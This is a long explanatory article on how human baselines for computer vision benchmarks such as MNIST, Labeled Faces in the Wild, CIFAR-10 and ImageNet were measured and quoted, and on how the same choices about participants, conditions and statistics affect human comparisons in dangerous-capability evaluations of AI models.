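# How human baselines were built for computer vision milestones, and what dangerous-capability evaluations inherit from them

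## What a human baseline is and the choices behind it

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on a test, under stated conditions, which researchers compare with a machine's score. If a program names the object in 93% of a set of photographs, a reader can learn little from that figure alone, because the photographs might be easy or nearly impossible. Claims that a machine is "human-level" or "superhuman" are usually based on comparing its score with the scores of people who took the same test.

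The best-known case comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. From 2010, an annual contest used 1,000 categories. Its organizers ranked programs by top-5 error, the share of images for which none of five guesses matches the reference label (the answer counted as correct). In 2015 a program's error fell below the human figure of 5.1%, which came from one person who had labeled 1,500 images. The 2026 textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* still gives about 5% as the error of "a trained human".

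Researchers also use small groups for comparisons with much more at stake. AI developers now test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared 12 biologists who had the model with six who had only the internet. Readers take numbers like these to be about people in general, even though they come from so few people. What such a number means depends heavily on how the researchers produced it, and others tend to leave out those details when they quote it.

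### Six choices

Anyone who builds a human baseline must decide who takes part, what training they get, how much time and which tools they have, what counts as an error, how to combine the individual scores, and what to conclude from the result. An invented example shows how much each choice can affect the baseline. Suppose a museum has a program that identifies the bird in a photograph from a list of 100 species. The program gets 170 of 200 photographs right, or 85%, and the museum wants to know whether a person would do as well.

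It could ask its office staff, who average 40%, or five members of a bird club, who average 75%. The program beats both groups, but only the second result would interest a birdwatcher. The people whose scores set the baseline are the baseline participants, and a label such as "expert" does not identify them very well. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warn that the word is open to wide interpretation. It can cover people whose expertise has little bearing on the threat in question.

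Suppose the club members spend an afternoon practicing with the museum's list of species, and their average rises to 80%, though their eyesight is no better. A score on such a test partly measures how well somebody knows the test. Russakovsky and colleagues (2014) describe the same effect in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, where an untrained person's most common mistake was to overlook the right category because they did not know it was on the list.

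With a field guide and no time limit, the club's average rises to 86%, which puts the program behind. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much viewing conditions matter. The study used 960 questions about images from ten existing benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), and 153 participants answered questions from this set. Some images stayed on the screen for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as the participant wished, and the question came either before or after the image. In the main online study, average accuracy was 66.9% when people saw the image briefly and then the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited viewing time. On one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat people in the first condition and six in the second, although the models had not changed.

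Even the more generous condition did not measure the best that people can do, because participants could not zoom in. On a benchmark about small details in large images, they scored only 60.6%, while the human score published with the benchmark was 98.95%. The comparison is rough, since Kang and colleagues used a sample of the items and offered only two answers to each. But readers of most published scores could not explain such a difference from the information given. The same team reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this type and found that 52 had no human baseline and only one gave a time limit for its human participants.

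Deciding what counts as an error, one of the six choices, requires judgment. Say 20 of the museum's photographs show two species, but the reference label names only one. If the museum accepts either bird, the club rises from 86% to 91% and the program from 85% to 87%, which widens the gap from one point to four. ImageNet has this problem on a large scale. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the labels of its validation images and judged about 12% of them incorrect; a third of the images needed more than one label. They then rescored AI models by top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the single best guess is right. Conventional image classifiers gained up to 1.2% from the new labels, and language models that accept images gained 5 to 6%. Because the gains differ, better labels can change the ranking as well as the scores.

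The museum also has to summarize the five members' results as one number. On the original labels, the members scored 78%, 82%, 86%, 90% and 94%. The average is 86% and the best score is 94%. If the museum counts a photograph as solved whenever at least one member got it right, the figure might be 99%. Each of these could be called "the human score". Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses different summaries for different tests. It compares the model with the average expert on a set of virology questions, and with both the 75th percentile and the best of 57 people on a biological sequence design task.

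The last choice is how to word the claim. The museum's result supports a claim like "five club members with a field guide averaged one point more than the program on these 200 photographs". Newspapers are more likely to print the broader claim that "people are better than machines at recognizing birds", which the result does not support. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which reported the first ImageNet error below 5.1%, has "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its subtitle, but states in the text that the result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognizing objects in general.

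### Too few items and too few people

If the museum repeated the exercise with the same six choices, the club's 86% could change because the photographs were different or because different members took part. These are separate sources of uncertainty, and using many photographs reduces only the first.

Researchers usually express such uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed from the data by a method that would capture the true value in a fixed share of repetitions of the study, most often 95%. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* images, a common approximation to the 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). An error of 5.1% on 1,500 images gives an interval of about 4.0% to 6.2% (this reference's own calculation). The meaning of the interval depends on what would change between repetitions. This formula assumes the same person and a new random sample of images, so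 the interval gives a fairly precise estimate of how that person would do on the rest of the test.

Results from one participant can't show how much people vary, so they can't be used to calculate an interval for people in general, however many images that person labels. Russakovsky and colleagues also tested a second person, whose error was about 12% on 258 images. The same formula gives that person's error rate a range of roughly 8% to 16% (again this reference's own calculation). The two people's ranges do not overlap, so luck with the images is unlikely to explain the gap. Practice is a better explanation, since the first person had trained on 500 images and the second on 100, but two people are too few to separate practice from talent.

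The organizers computed intervals for the contest programs by repeatedly resampling the test images at random and rescoring each program on each sample. This is reasonable for a finished program, because the program is fixed and the intervals only need to show how its score might vary on other images. A person in a human baseline, however, usually represents other people too.

In the museum's case, the five scores are far apart. If the five members were drawn at random from the club, the 95% interval for the club's average on these photographs runs from about 78% to 94%, and the program's 85% is well inside it. Using ten times as many photographs would barely narrow that interval, but testing twenty members with the same spread of scores would narrow it to about 83% to 89%.

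Research budgets force a trade between the number of items and the number of responses to each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) presents a method for choosing both numbers before a study begins, and notes that nearly all AI evaluations account only for variation between items. In studies where people rate the quality of machine-written text, the most common design at a leading language-processing conference in 2019 had three raters and 100 items, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). With the variability typical of such data, that design could reliably detect only a very large difference between two systems, around a fifth of the rating scale.

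A baseline from one person is still useful. A single careful person can show that a human is able to reach an error of 5.1%, and Russakovsky and colleagues worded their main conclusion in much the same way, writing that a trained annotator "is capable of outperforming the best model". The same number is misleading when it is presented as the performance of humans in general.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

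A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could carry out, or give serious help with, a severe harm such as a biological attack or a major break-in to computer systems. Many leading developers have committed to running such tests regularly. According to McCaslin and colleagues, these tests are a key part of the companies' own safety policies, the voluntary commitments they made to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

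Dangerous-capability evaluations need a human comparison for two reasons. The first, which also applied to ImageNet, is that a score is hard to interpret on its own. A model that answers 60% of a set of hard biology questions correctly may or may not be a worry. Developers could compare each model only with the one before, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that every new model would then look like a small step from the last, even as the absolute level climbed. Human skill changes more slowly, so it is a steadier reference. The second reason is that the danger depends partly on what people can do. One central fear is that a model will let an inexperienced person do what used to take years of training, and nobody can check that without knowing what inexperienced and trained people manage on their own. Some developers also use human scores to set thresholds, which are results they treat as the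 sign of a capability of concern.

On ImageNet, a human baseline that was too low would have made the machine look better than it was. In a risk report, it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can happen when participants have too little time, poor tools or no reason to try hard. Setting the baseline too high seems at least as serious a mistake, because a model can fall well short of outstanding specialists and still be a great help to an amateur.

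### Three designs

The museum's test uses the simplest design, in which people and the model do the same task and the evaluators compare their scores. Anthropic used this design with virology questions that include images. Experts averaged 0.221 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574.

Another design compares people who have an AI model with people who do not. A randomized controlled trial assigns the model at random, so that a difference in results doesn't simply reflect who likes using AI. The people without the model form the control arm, which serves the same purpose as the human baseline in the first design. Uplift is the change in what people achieve when they have an AI model, compared with people who have only other tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting definitions of the term,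 including OpenAI's occasional use of it for the improvement from one model version to the next. It also finds that many capability thresholds refer to human abilities without specifying whether the humans have AI help. This omission matters more as AI tools become common. Anthropic addresses it by measuring uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023.

Evaluators also record how long people need for a task, either to grade its difficulty or to see how much faster people become with help. The evaluation group METR measured this speedup in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It gave participants eight hours of working time to make a piece of AI training software run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the older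 model's users reached in eight. No group worked without AI, so the pilot measured the newer model's gain over the older one, not over unaided work.

An evaluation's design can determine how alarming a model looks, because answering questions and guiding a person through a long task are different abilities. Claude Mythos Preview scored more than twice the expert average on the virology questions. But when Anthropic had biologists use the same model to write a detailed plan for a difficult laboratory task, their plans contained an average of 4.3 out of 18 possible errors that would each have made the work fail, and no one produced a complete plan.

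### Two senses of "inherit"

Dangerous-capability evaluations can inherit from the vision tests in two senses. The first is documented descent, where a source shows that later evaluators took a method or lesson from earlier work. For instance, McCaslin and colleagues cite research on the human baselines of machine-learning benchmarks when they caution against small groups of participants. The second is recurrence, where the same choice appears again, whether or not anyone borrowed it. ImageNet's single annotator and Anthropic's control arm of six people are an example. Skilled people's time is expensive in both fields, and that alone could explain why both used so few people.

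## Before 2014: human scores for digits, faces, traffic signs and small photographs

ImageNet's use of a single annotator fitted an older habit in computer vision. In the 1990s, researchers measuring how well people did on a test often labeled some of the images themselves and reported the result in a sentence or two, and others then quoted the number for years. By about 2010, some teams were recruiting larger groups and describing what the participants saw. But those studies produced several human scores for the same test, so how well the machine seemed to do depended on which score a reader picked.

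### Handwritten digits

Reading isolated handwritten digits was a standard problem in machine vision, with uses in sorting mail and processing forms. Publications from the 1990s report three human error rates for this task, each on a different set of digits: 2.5%, 1.6% and 0.2%.

The 2.5% human error rate is for 2,007 digits from US envelopes. Simard, Le Cun and Denker (1993) reported in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* that two members of their group at AT&T Bell Laboratories had labeled the whole set by hand. The group's new program had an error rate of 2.6%, so it looked about as good as a person. But many of the human mistakes probably had little to do with reading ability. Software had cut the digits out of the ZIP codes, and LeCun, Jackel and colleagues (1995) reported in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that about 2% of the test images were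 "butchered". A fragment of a 7, for example, could look exactly like a 1. The group left these images in the test to stay objective.

Simard and colleagues also scored the two people's labels against each other, and the error was again 2.5%. Each person made about 50 mistakes, but they disagreed on only about 50 images, so they must have both mislabeled at least 25 of the same images, compared with about one expected by chance (this reference's own calculation).

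A later study found an error rate close to the 2.5% figure. Chaaban and Scheessele (2007), in *Human Performance on the USPS Database*, paid four students $30 each to identify the same 2,007 digits, one at a time on a screen, over three sessions of about an hour. Their average error was 2.57%, or 2.37% after excluding four digits whose reference labels were apparently wrong. Three of the students had the same score, and the fourth made 18 more mistakes.

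Chaaban and Scheessele ran the study partly because they could not check the original figure. They traced it to an internal AT&T report from 1991, but neither of the report's authors could produce a copy. They also distrusted a 2002 experiment in which four people had an error rate of only 1.51%. The participants read from printed sheets of about 120 digits, so they could compare a puzzling digit with its neighbors. They also wrote their answers by hand, so somebody then had to read their handwriting. The complaint about handwriting seems fair, but letting people compare digits is less clearly a flaw, since a program also sees thousands of other digits during training.

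The 1.6% human error rate comes from a contest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in 1992. *Tangent distance*, a later paper by Simard, LeCun, Denker and Victorri, reports this figure for the contest's digits and credits NIST. It probably comes from an experiment in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992). Jon Geist classified 10,000 of the contest's roughly 59,000 digits and had an error rate of 1.57%, almost the same as the best program's 1.56%.

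Geist had answered with a question mark whenever he found a digit ambiguous, and the scoring rule counted every question mark as an error. This reference calculates from the rates in the report that about 122 of his 157 errors were question marks and about 35 were wrong answers. Geist and Wilkinson called the apparent tie misleading and estimated that guessing could have lowered his error rate to between 0.96% and 1.45%.

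The 0.2% is the best known of the three figures and has the least evidence to support it. It is an estimate of human error on MNIST, a set that LeCun and colleagues made by mixing NIST's digits and that became a standard benchmark. They compared their best program's error of 0.7% with "our estimate of human performance, 0.2%", but did not explain who had taken the test, how many images they saw or how the test was run. *Tangent distance* adds that the measurement used only "a small subsample of the database" and calls for caution. If the subsample had 500 digits, 0.2% would mean a single mistake, and the 95% interval would run from almost zero to about 1.1% (this reference's own calculation), which includes the program's 0.7%.

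Later authors repeated the 0.2% figure with little of the original caution. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, noted that nobody had determined the human error for the whole test set. But he put 0.2% at the top of a long table of machine results and cited the paper by Simard and colleagues, whose text does not contain the figure. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) then reported an error of 0.23% and described their method as the first to reach "near-human performance" on MNIST. Their method made 23 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits, and a person with a 0.2% error rate would make 20.

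### Faces

Labeled Faces in the Wild contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Its standard test is to decide whether the two photographs in each of 6,000 pairs show the same person. Kumar, Berg and colleagues published the first human scores in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (2009). They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and ten workers judged each pair. The workers saw no training examples, and the study did not select them for skill, unlike later studies of forensic face examiners.

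The workers rated how confident they were that the two photographs showed the same person. Kumar and colleagues averaged the ten replies for each pair, which gave an accuracy of 99.20%. This figure is closer to a panel's score than to the average human performance they said it estimated, because averaging the replies before scoring them can hide one person's mistake. Suppose ten people each judged 90% of the pairs correctly and made their mistakes independently. A majority would be right on about 99.8% of pairs (this reference's own calculation). Real people tend to make mistakes on the same hard pairs, so averaging probably helped less than this.

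The team then repeated the test with altered photographs. When they blacked out nearly everything except the face, accuracy fell to 97.53%, and people made about three times as many errors. When they hid the face and left the rest of the picture, accuracy was still 94.27%.

That last score shows that people could answer most of the test without comparing faces. They could go by hair, a background that two photographs shared, or a setting such as a sports match or press conference. The 99.20% therefore measures how well people match whole photographs. Kumar and colleagues concluded that face recognition programs should ignore everything outside the face, because such clues could raise scores without improving performance in real use. Their own programs did ignore it, and the best reached 85.29%. The human score on the tight crop is the fairest comparison for such programs.

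Researchers at Facebook made that comparison in 2014 with a program called DeepFace. Their paper, subtitled "Closing the Gap to Human-Level Performance in Face Verification", compared DeepFace's score of 97.35% with the 97.53% that people scored on the tight crop, a difference of about 11 of the 6,000 pairs. "Human-level" here meant the level of people who could see only part of each picture. The researchers had good reason to use this lower figure, since DeepFace also worked from cropped faces, but DeepFace made more than three times as many errors as the workers who saw the full photographs.

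### Traffic signs

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark has two human scores for the same test, and Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues explained how they obtained each in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). The test set had 12,630 images of road signs in 43 categories that the team had cut from video taken from a moving car. Participants saw three versions of each image (the original, an enlargement, and an enlargement with more contrast) and clicked on the matching category.

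In the first experiment, 32 people labeled random batches of 400 images, so that each test image received exactly one answer. Their average accuracy was 98.84%. This design covers a large test with little labeling, but it makes individuals hard to compare, because someone with a low score might have been worse at the task or might have received harder images.

In the second experiment, one person labeled all 12,630 images over several sessions. To choose that person, the team had eight people label the same 500 images from a separate set and picked the most accurate. Stallkamp and colleagues compared this to model selection, in which developers try several versions of a program and keep the best. The chosen person scored 99.22%. Luck in the tryout could not inflate this score, because the tryout used different images, but the score is still that of the best of eight people, after 500 images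 of practice.

The winning program, a committee of neural networks, scored 99.46%, which is about 68 mistakes. The best person made about 99, or 1.4 times as many, and the group of 32 made about 147, or 2.1 times as many (this reference's own calculations). Cireşan and colleagues, who built the program, wrote that their method "outperforms humans by a factor of two" on a traffic sign benchmark, which fits the average but not the best individual.

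Stallkamp and colleagues used the best individual for their main comparison, and the program's lead over that person was still statistically significant. The benchmark's public results page, run by the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, has only one "Human Performance" entry, which is the average. Another program, with 98.97%, ranks above that entry but would rank below it if the page used the best individual.

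The average score is more useful for comparing a program with ordinary people, while the best individual's score gives a better idea of what a person can achieve on these images. Neither shows how well a driver would recognize signs on the road, where a sign grows larger as the car approaches and the surroundings help identify it. More than 70% of the best person's errors were on speed limit signs, which were especially hard to read at low resolution. That person made no mistakes on images larger than 45 pixels. The winning program did much better than the best person on speed limit signs, but slightly worse on danger signs, mandatory signs and signs with a unique shape.

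### Small photographs

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny color photographs in ten categories, including birds, cats and dogs. Its human score comes from a 2011 blog post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*. He labeled 400 of the images over a weekend. His software showed him one image at a time, and he pressed a number key to choose the category. He got about 94% right and attributed his errors to "really unfair" images, examples of which are in the post.

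With 400 images, the formula from the previous section gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06/400), or about 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 91.7% to 96.3%. The Wilson method, which works better for rates close to 100%, gives 91.2% to 95.9%. Both intervals are this reference's own calculations and cover only Karpathy's accuracy.

In 2011 this uncertainty hardly mattered. The best program was right on about 80% of the test images, far below any plausible estimate of Karpathy's accuracy. He expected improvement beyond 80% to be difficult and thought programs might reach 85 to 90% at most. In 2015 he added a note calling this prediction "way off", because the best result had reached 95%.

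By then the margin mattered, because a score of 95% lies inside the interval. The 400 images therefore cannot show whether the best program had overtaken even this one person. Karpathy would have needed to label about 2,200 images to measure his accuracy to within one point (this reference's own calculation). He later measured his own accuracy on ImageNet too, and he mentions on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human" for that work.

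## 2014 and 2015: how one annotator's error rate became human level on ImageNet

In late August 2014, Karpathy was a doctoral student at Stanford University and shared office space with the organizers of the ImageNet contest. That year's winner was GoogLeNet, a convolutional network (ConvNet) from Google with a top-5 error of 6.7%. Karpathy thought this result would make sense only next to a human one, so he measured human error on the same test, and about a week later he had a figure of 5.1%. His blog post *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014) describes how he did it. The formal results are in one section of *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, which he wrote with eleven others. By February 2015, research teams at Microsoft and Google were citing his error rate as the level of human performance.

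### A list with 120 breeds of dog

The contest's test set had 100,000 photographs, 100 for each of 1,000 categories. In 2010 the organizers drew the first list of categories at random from ImageNet and removed the obscure ones by hand. For 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, for a total of 120 breeds. This probably made the human score worse, since more than a third of Karpathy's mistakes involved categories that look alike, such as breeds of dog or species of bird.

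Karpathy explained that a person could make errors when judged against labels supplied by other people because those people had answered a much easier question. To fill the category "Border terrier", the organizers searched the web for pictures and asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether each one showed a Border terrier, not which of 1,000 categories it belonged to. The workers had a definition and a link to Wikipedia. An image entered the category only if a convincing majority said yes, and the organizers required more agreement for a difficult category like "Burmese cat" than for "cat".

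Nor did the workers list everything else in the picture. A photograph of a dog beside a bicycle might have entered the collection through a search for either one, and its single reference label depends on which. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels and concluded that 99.7% were correct. A label can pass such a check and still be only one of several good answers. (Volkov and colleagues' 2026 recheck of the validation images was much less favorable.)

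### Finding somebody who could do it

Karpathy built a web page that showed one test image beside the full list of categories. Each category had a title and a row of 13 example photographs from the training set. Similar categories were next to each other, so all the motor vehicles formed one block. The user could scroll through the list or search it by text before clicking five answers.

Karpathy first thought of putting the task on Mechanical Turk, and then of paying undergraduates. But the task was extremely hard even for friends in the lab who had worked with the contest's categories for some time. He organized a "labeling party" for the lab's own experts. He also tried a page that used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list from 1,000 categories to about 100. People still overlooked the right category and had error rates as high as 13 to 15%. He decided that the most efficient way to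 get close to GoogLeNet was to go through the training himself.

Labeling from the shortened list was an informal early trial of people working with AI help. Colleagues who had GoogLeNet's suggestions apparently made about twice as many errors as GoogLeNet did alone. Karpathy did not report how many colleagues took part or how many images they labeled, so their error rates are only a rough guide.

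Karpathy chose himself because he was looking for someone who could compete with GoogLeNet, and he gave up on people who could not. This is a sensible way to find out whether any person can beat the program, but it biases his 5.1% error rate toward good performance as an estimate of how well people generally do. The results in the published paper omit his colleagues' error rates of 13 to 15%. Stallkamp and colleagues had also picked a strong performer, but they published a group average as well.

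Russakovsky and colleagues called their two participants "expert annotators", meaning people who had learned to recognize a large share of the 1,000 categories by practicing on a few hundred images. Neither had to be an expert on dogs or birds, although Karpathy wrote that he "became very good at identifying breeds of dogs" along the way. He practiced on 500 validation images and then labeled 1,500 test images. At an average of about one a minute, all 2,000 images would take roughly 33 hours (this reference's own calculation), and he enjoyed only about the first 200. He recognized some objects at once, but a breed of dog or a species of monkey could take several minutes.

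The web page was also part of the test conditions. Without its example photographs or text search, Karpathy's error rate would presumably have been higher. Russakovsky and colleagues counted the need to design tasks for people very carefully among their main lessons from five years of the contest, and wrote that the first version of a labeling interface was "always bad". They had learned this both from collecting labels and from measuring human accuracy.

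He built the page, took the test and helped to analyze the mistakes. Taking the test helped him as an analyst, because only the person who made a mistake can say whether he considered the right category and rejected it or never thought of it. But the explanations of the human errors therefore depend partly on his own account.

### One program, two opposite results

The second annotator practiced on 100 images and labeled 258. (The blog post gives the number as 280.) Russakovsky and colleagues compared each annotator with GoogLeNet on the images that the annotator had labeled:

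| | Annotator 1 (Karpathy) | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Only the person right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Total images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Person's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error | 6.8% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet had a higher error rate than the first annotator and a lower one than the second. If the second annotator had been the only one to take the test, the paper would have reported in 2014 that a program had outperformed a trained person. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that people need a lot of training to be competitive on this test.

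Their breakdown of the mistakes supports this conclusion. They attributed 48.8% of the second annotator's errors, and about 24% of Karpathy's, to overlooking a category that was on the list. The second annotator made this mistake on about 5.9% of the images they labeled and Karpathy on 1.2% of his, which accounts for about two-thirds of the seven-point gap between them (this reference's own calculations). Practice with the list should reduce this kind of mistake, so most of the gap probably comes from practice. A larger comparison came only in 2020, when Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested five trained labelers for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*.

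### Failing to see and failing to know

Karpathy made 76 mistakes on the 1,500 images he labeled, and GoogLeNet made 102 on the same images. Russakovsky and colleagues inspected these mistakes and sorted most of them by cause. We calculated the last row of the table by subtraction, assuming that the other rows do not overlap.

| Cause | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained categories, such as breeds of dog | 28 | 7 |
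| Unaware that the category was on the list | 18 | no count given |
| Too few example images | 4 | no count given |
| Several objects in the image | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong reference label | about 5 | about 5 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changed color or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Abstract depiction, such as a sketch or plush toy | 0 | 6 |
| Other causes | about 9 | about 25 |

Small objects, filters and abstract depictions, the causes most closely related to sight, account for 41 of GoogLeNet's errors and none of Karpathy's. (One image he got wrong had a filter, but the filter did not cause the mistake.) The paper attributes this to people's good use of context. For example, a person can infer from a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand that the hand is holding a quill. People also did better on unusual viewpoints, partly hidden objects and images where reading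 text helped, such as a plain container labeled "face powder".

The 18 errors from unawareness measure how well the annotator knew the list of categories. The missed label was usually obvious once someone pointed it out, so the annotator had seen the object well enough. GoogLeNet could not make this mistake in the same way, because it scores every category for each image.

The four errors from too few examples similarly come from not knowing how widely the dataset applies a name. The paper's example is the Kelpie, an Australian sheepdog. If all 13 example photographs show a black dog, a user may wrongly rule out a brown one. The programs had between 732 and 1,300 training images for each category.

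Fine-grained errors are harder to classify. The annotator could see that the animal was a dog but could not say which of 120 breeds it was. Telling two terriers apart requires noticing small differences and knowing which ones matter. Russakovsky and colleagues expected specialists in particular kinds of animals to make many fewer of these errors, which suggests that they saw the problem mainly as one of knowledge. This was the only listed cause for which GoogLeNet made clearly fewer errors than the annotator. Excluding fine-grained errors, Karpathy made 48 mistakes and GoogLeNet 95 (this reference's own calculation).

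The remaining two causes of error come from the labels. First, when a photograph contains many objects from the list, neither good sight nor knowledge of the categories is enough to tell which one the reference label refers to. Five guesses help, but these images often had many more than five candidates. People may have a slight advantage here because they can often tell what the photographer meant to show. Second, when the reference label is wrong, a correct answer is counted as an error.

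About two-thirds of Karpathy's errors came from gaps in knowledge, and over a fifth came from the labels. No error was traced to an object he couldn't make out. The 5.1% error rate is therefore a poor measure of human vision. It is a better measure of how a person would do if hired to sort photographs into these 1,000 categories, because that person would also confuse breeds and forget categories. The phrase "human performance on ImageNet" can mean either, so the two are easy to mix up.

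### A better test of the difference

Karpathy's lead over GoogLeNet was 1.7 percentage points, or 26 images. To check whether luck with the sample could explain it, Russakovsky and colleagues used a standard test for comparing two proportions. GoogLeNet's error was 102/1,500, or 6.80%, and Karpathy's was 76/1,500, or 5.07%. The test starts by assuming that both have the same true error rate and estimates it by pooling the results: *p* = 178/3,000, or 5.93%. The typical chance difference between two samples of 1,500 images is then

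√(2 × 0.0593 × 0.9407 / 1,500) = 0.0086, or 0.86 percentage points.

The observed difference is 2.01 standard errors. If Karpathy and GoogLeNet were equally accurate, Karpathy would lead by at least this much in about 2.2% of samples, which matches the paper's p = 0.022. The test is one-sided, so it counts only leads for Karpathy. Counting equally large leads for either side would double the p-value to 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

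Karpathy and GoogLeNet labeled the same images, but the formula treats their error rates as if they came from separate samples. An image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have failed on about five images, but both failed on 30 (this reference's own calculation). Their error consistency, meaning how much more often they failed on the same images than their accuracies alone would produce, was therefore well above zero. A test that ignores this overestimates how much the difference between their error rates would vary by chance.

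A paired test, such as McNemar's, suits the data better. It sets aside the 1,382 images on which both were right or both were wrong, since these can't show who is better. That leaves 118 images where exactly one of them was right. If the two were equally good, each of these images would be like the toss of a fair coin, and Karpathy would win about 59. He won 72. The test statistic is

(72 − 46) / √(72 + 46) = 2.39,

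which gives a one-sided p of about 0.008. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives about 0.011. The 95% interval for his lead runs from about 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points. (These are this reference's own calculations, as are the other test results and intervals in the rest of this section.)

The paired test thus makes the evidence for Karpathy's lead about twice as strong as the published figure suggests. In the same test, the second annotator was right on only eight of the 32 images that exactly one side classified correctly. The exact one-sided p for GoogLeNet's lead is 0.0035, so the evidence that the program beat the second annotator is stronger than the evidence that it lost to Karpathy. Both differences are probably real, but each result applies to only one person.

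### Counting two people as one

The two annotators had 204 labeled images in common. Both were right on 174, only Karpathy on 19, only the second annotator on six, and neither on five. Russakovsky and colleagues used these counts to estimate the error rate of an "optimistic" human, who gets an image right if either annotator did. That rate was 2.4% (five of the 204 images), compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same images.

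The rule is generous in two ways. Each annotator had five guesses, so the optimistic human has up to ten, while GoogLeNet has five. And when only one annotator is right, the rule always counts the correct answer, whereas a real team would have to choose without knowing which answer was correct and would sometimes choose wrongly. The 2.4% is better understood as the lowest error these two people could achieve together by choosing between their existing answers.

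This error rate is also very uncertain. Five errors in 204 images give a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 5.6%, which includes both GoogLeNet's error on those images and Karpathy's 5.1%. The researchers judged that two of the five images had wrong reference labels, so only three were clear failures.

Russakovsky and colleagues inferred that the annotators' mistakes did not overlap strongly and that groups of people might do better than individuals. The second annotator was right on six of the 11 images that Karpathy got wrong, which offers some support. But both got the other five wrong, and unrelated mistakes would have coincided on only one or two images, so their mistakes were probably somewhat related.

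Under the same rule, Karpathy and GoogLeNet together had an error of 2.0%, because they both failed on only 30 of the 1,500 images. A person and a program together were therefore potentially at least as good as two people. Achieving that error rate in practice is a separate problem, as Karpathy's colleagues had found when they worked from GoogLeNet's suggestions.

The paper also gives an "optimistic" score for machines, calculated by a stricter rule. For each of the 1,000 categories, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result of any program entered from 2012 to 2014, which gave an average error of 5.4%. This rule picks the best program once per category of 100 test images, while the human version picks the better annotator for every image, which leaves much more room for luck. The human score of 2.4% and the machine score of 5.4% are therefore not comparable, even though both are called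 "optimistic".

### The claims of February 2015

Five months after Karpathy's post, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that their program had a top-5 error of 4.94%, which the contest's server calculated on all 100,000 test images. They wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first result to surpass "human-level performance", which they took to be Karpathy's 5.1%. In the same month, *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), a paper about a way to train networks faster, reported an error of 4.82% for a program from Google. Its abstract describes the result as "exceeding the accuracy of human raters".

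These margins are tiny on a test the size of Karpathy's. He got 76 of 1,500 images wrong. A program with an error rate of 4.94% would be expected to get about 74 wrong on a sample of that size, and one with 4.82% about 72. The claims of surpassing human performance depended on differences equivalent to about two and four images.

The evidence that Karpathy beat the best program of 2014 was much stronger than the evidence that the programs of February 2015 beat him. The simple formula gave a 95% interval of 4.0% to 6.2% for his error rate, and an exact method moves the upper end to about 6.3%. The error rates of both 2015 programs are well inside this range. If Karpathy's true error rate were exactly 4.94%, he would still do at least as badly as he did in roughly four samples out of ten. A lead as large as his over GoogLeNet would arise by chance in only about one sample in fifty, even by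 the weaker of the two tests.

The programs' scores were precise enough, since testing on 100,000 images gave a margin of error of only about 0.13 percentage points. Karpathy's sample also seems to have been typical, as GoogLeNet's error was 6.8% on his sample and 6.7% on the full test. The human score was the weak point because it was based on only 1,500 answers. A program would have needed an error of about 4% or less before anyone could say with much confidence that it was better than Karpathy, let alone better than people in general.

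The two 2015 papers also compared committees of networks with one person working alone. The programs from Microsoft and Google each combined six networks. GoogLeNet combined seven, each of which processed 144 different crops of every image. No single network in the 2015 papers beat Karpathy's figure. The best had an error of 5.71% in He and colleagues' results and 5.82% in Ioffe and Szegedy's, both on the validation images. A committee is a perfectly good way to label photographs, but the 2014 study had already suggested that groups of people would make fewer errors than one person.

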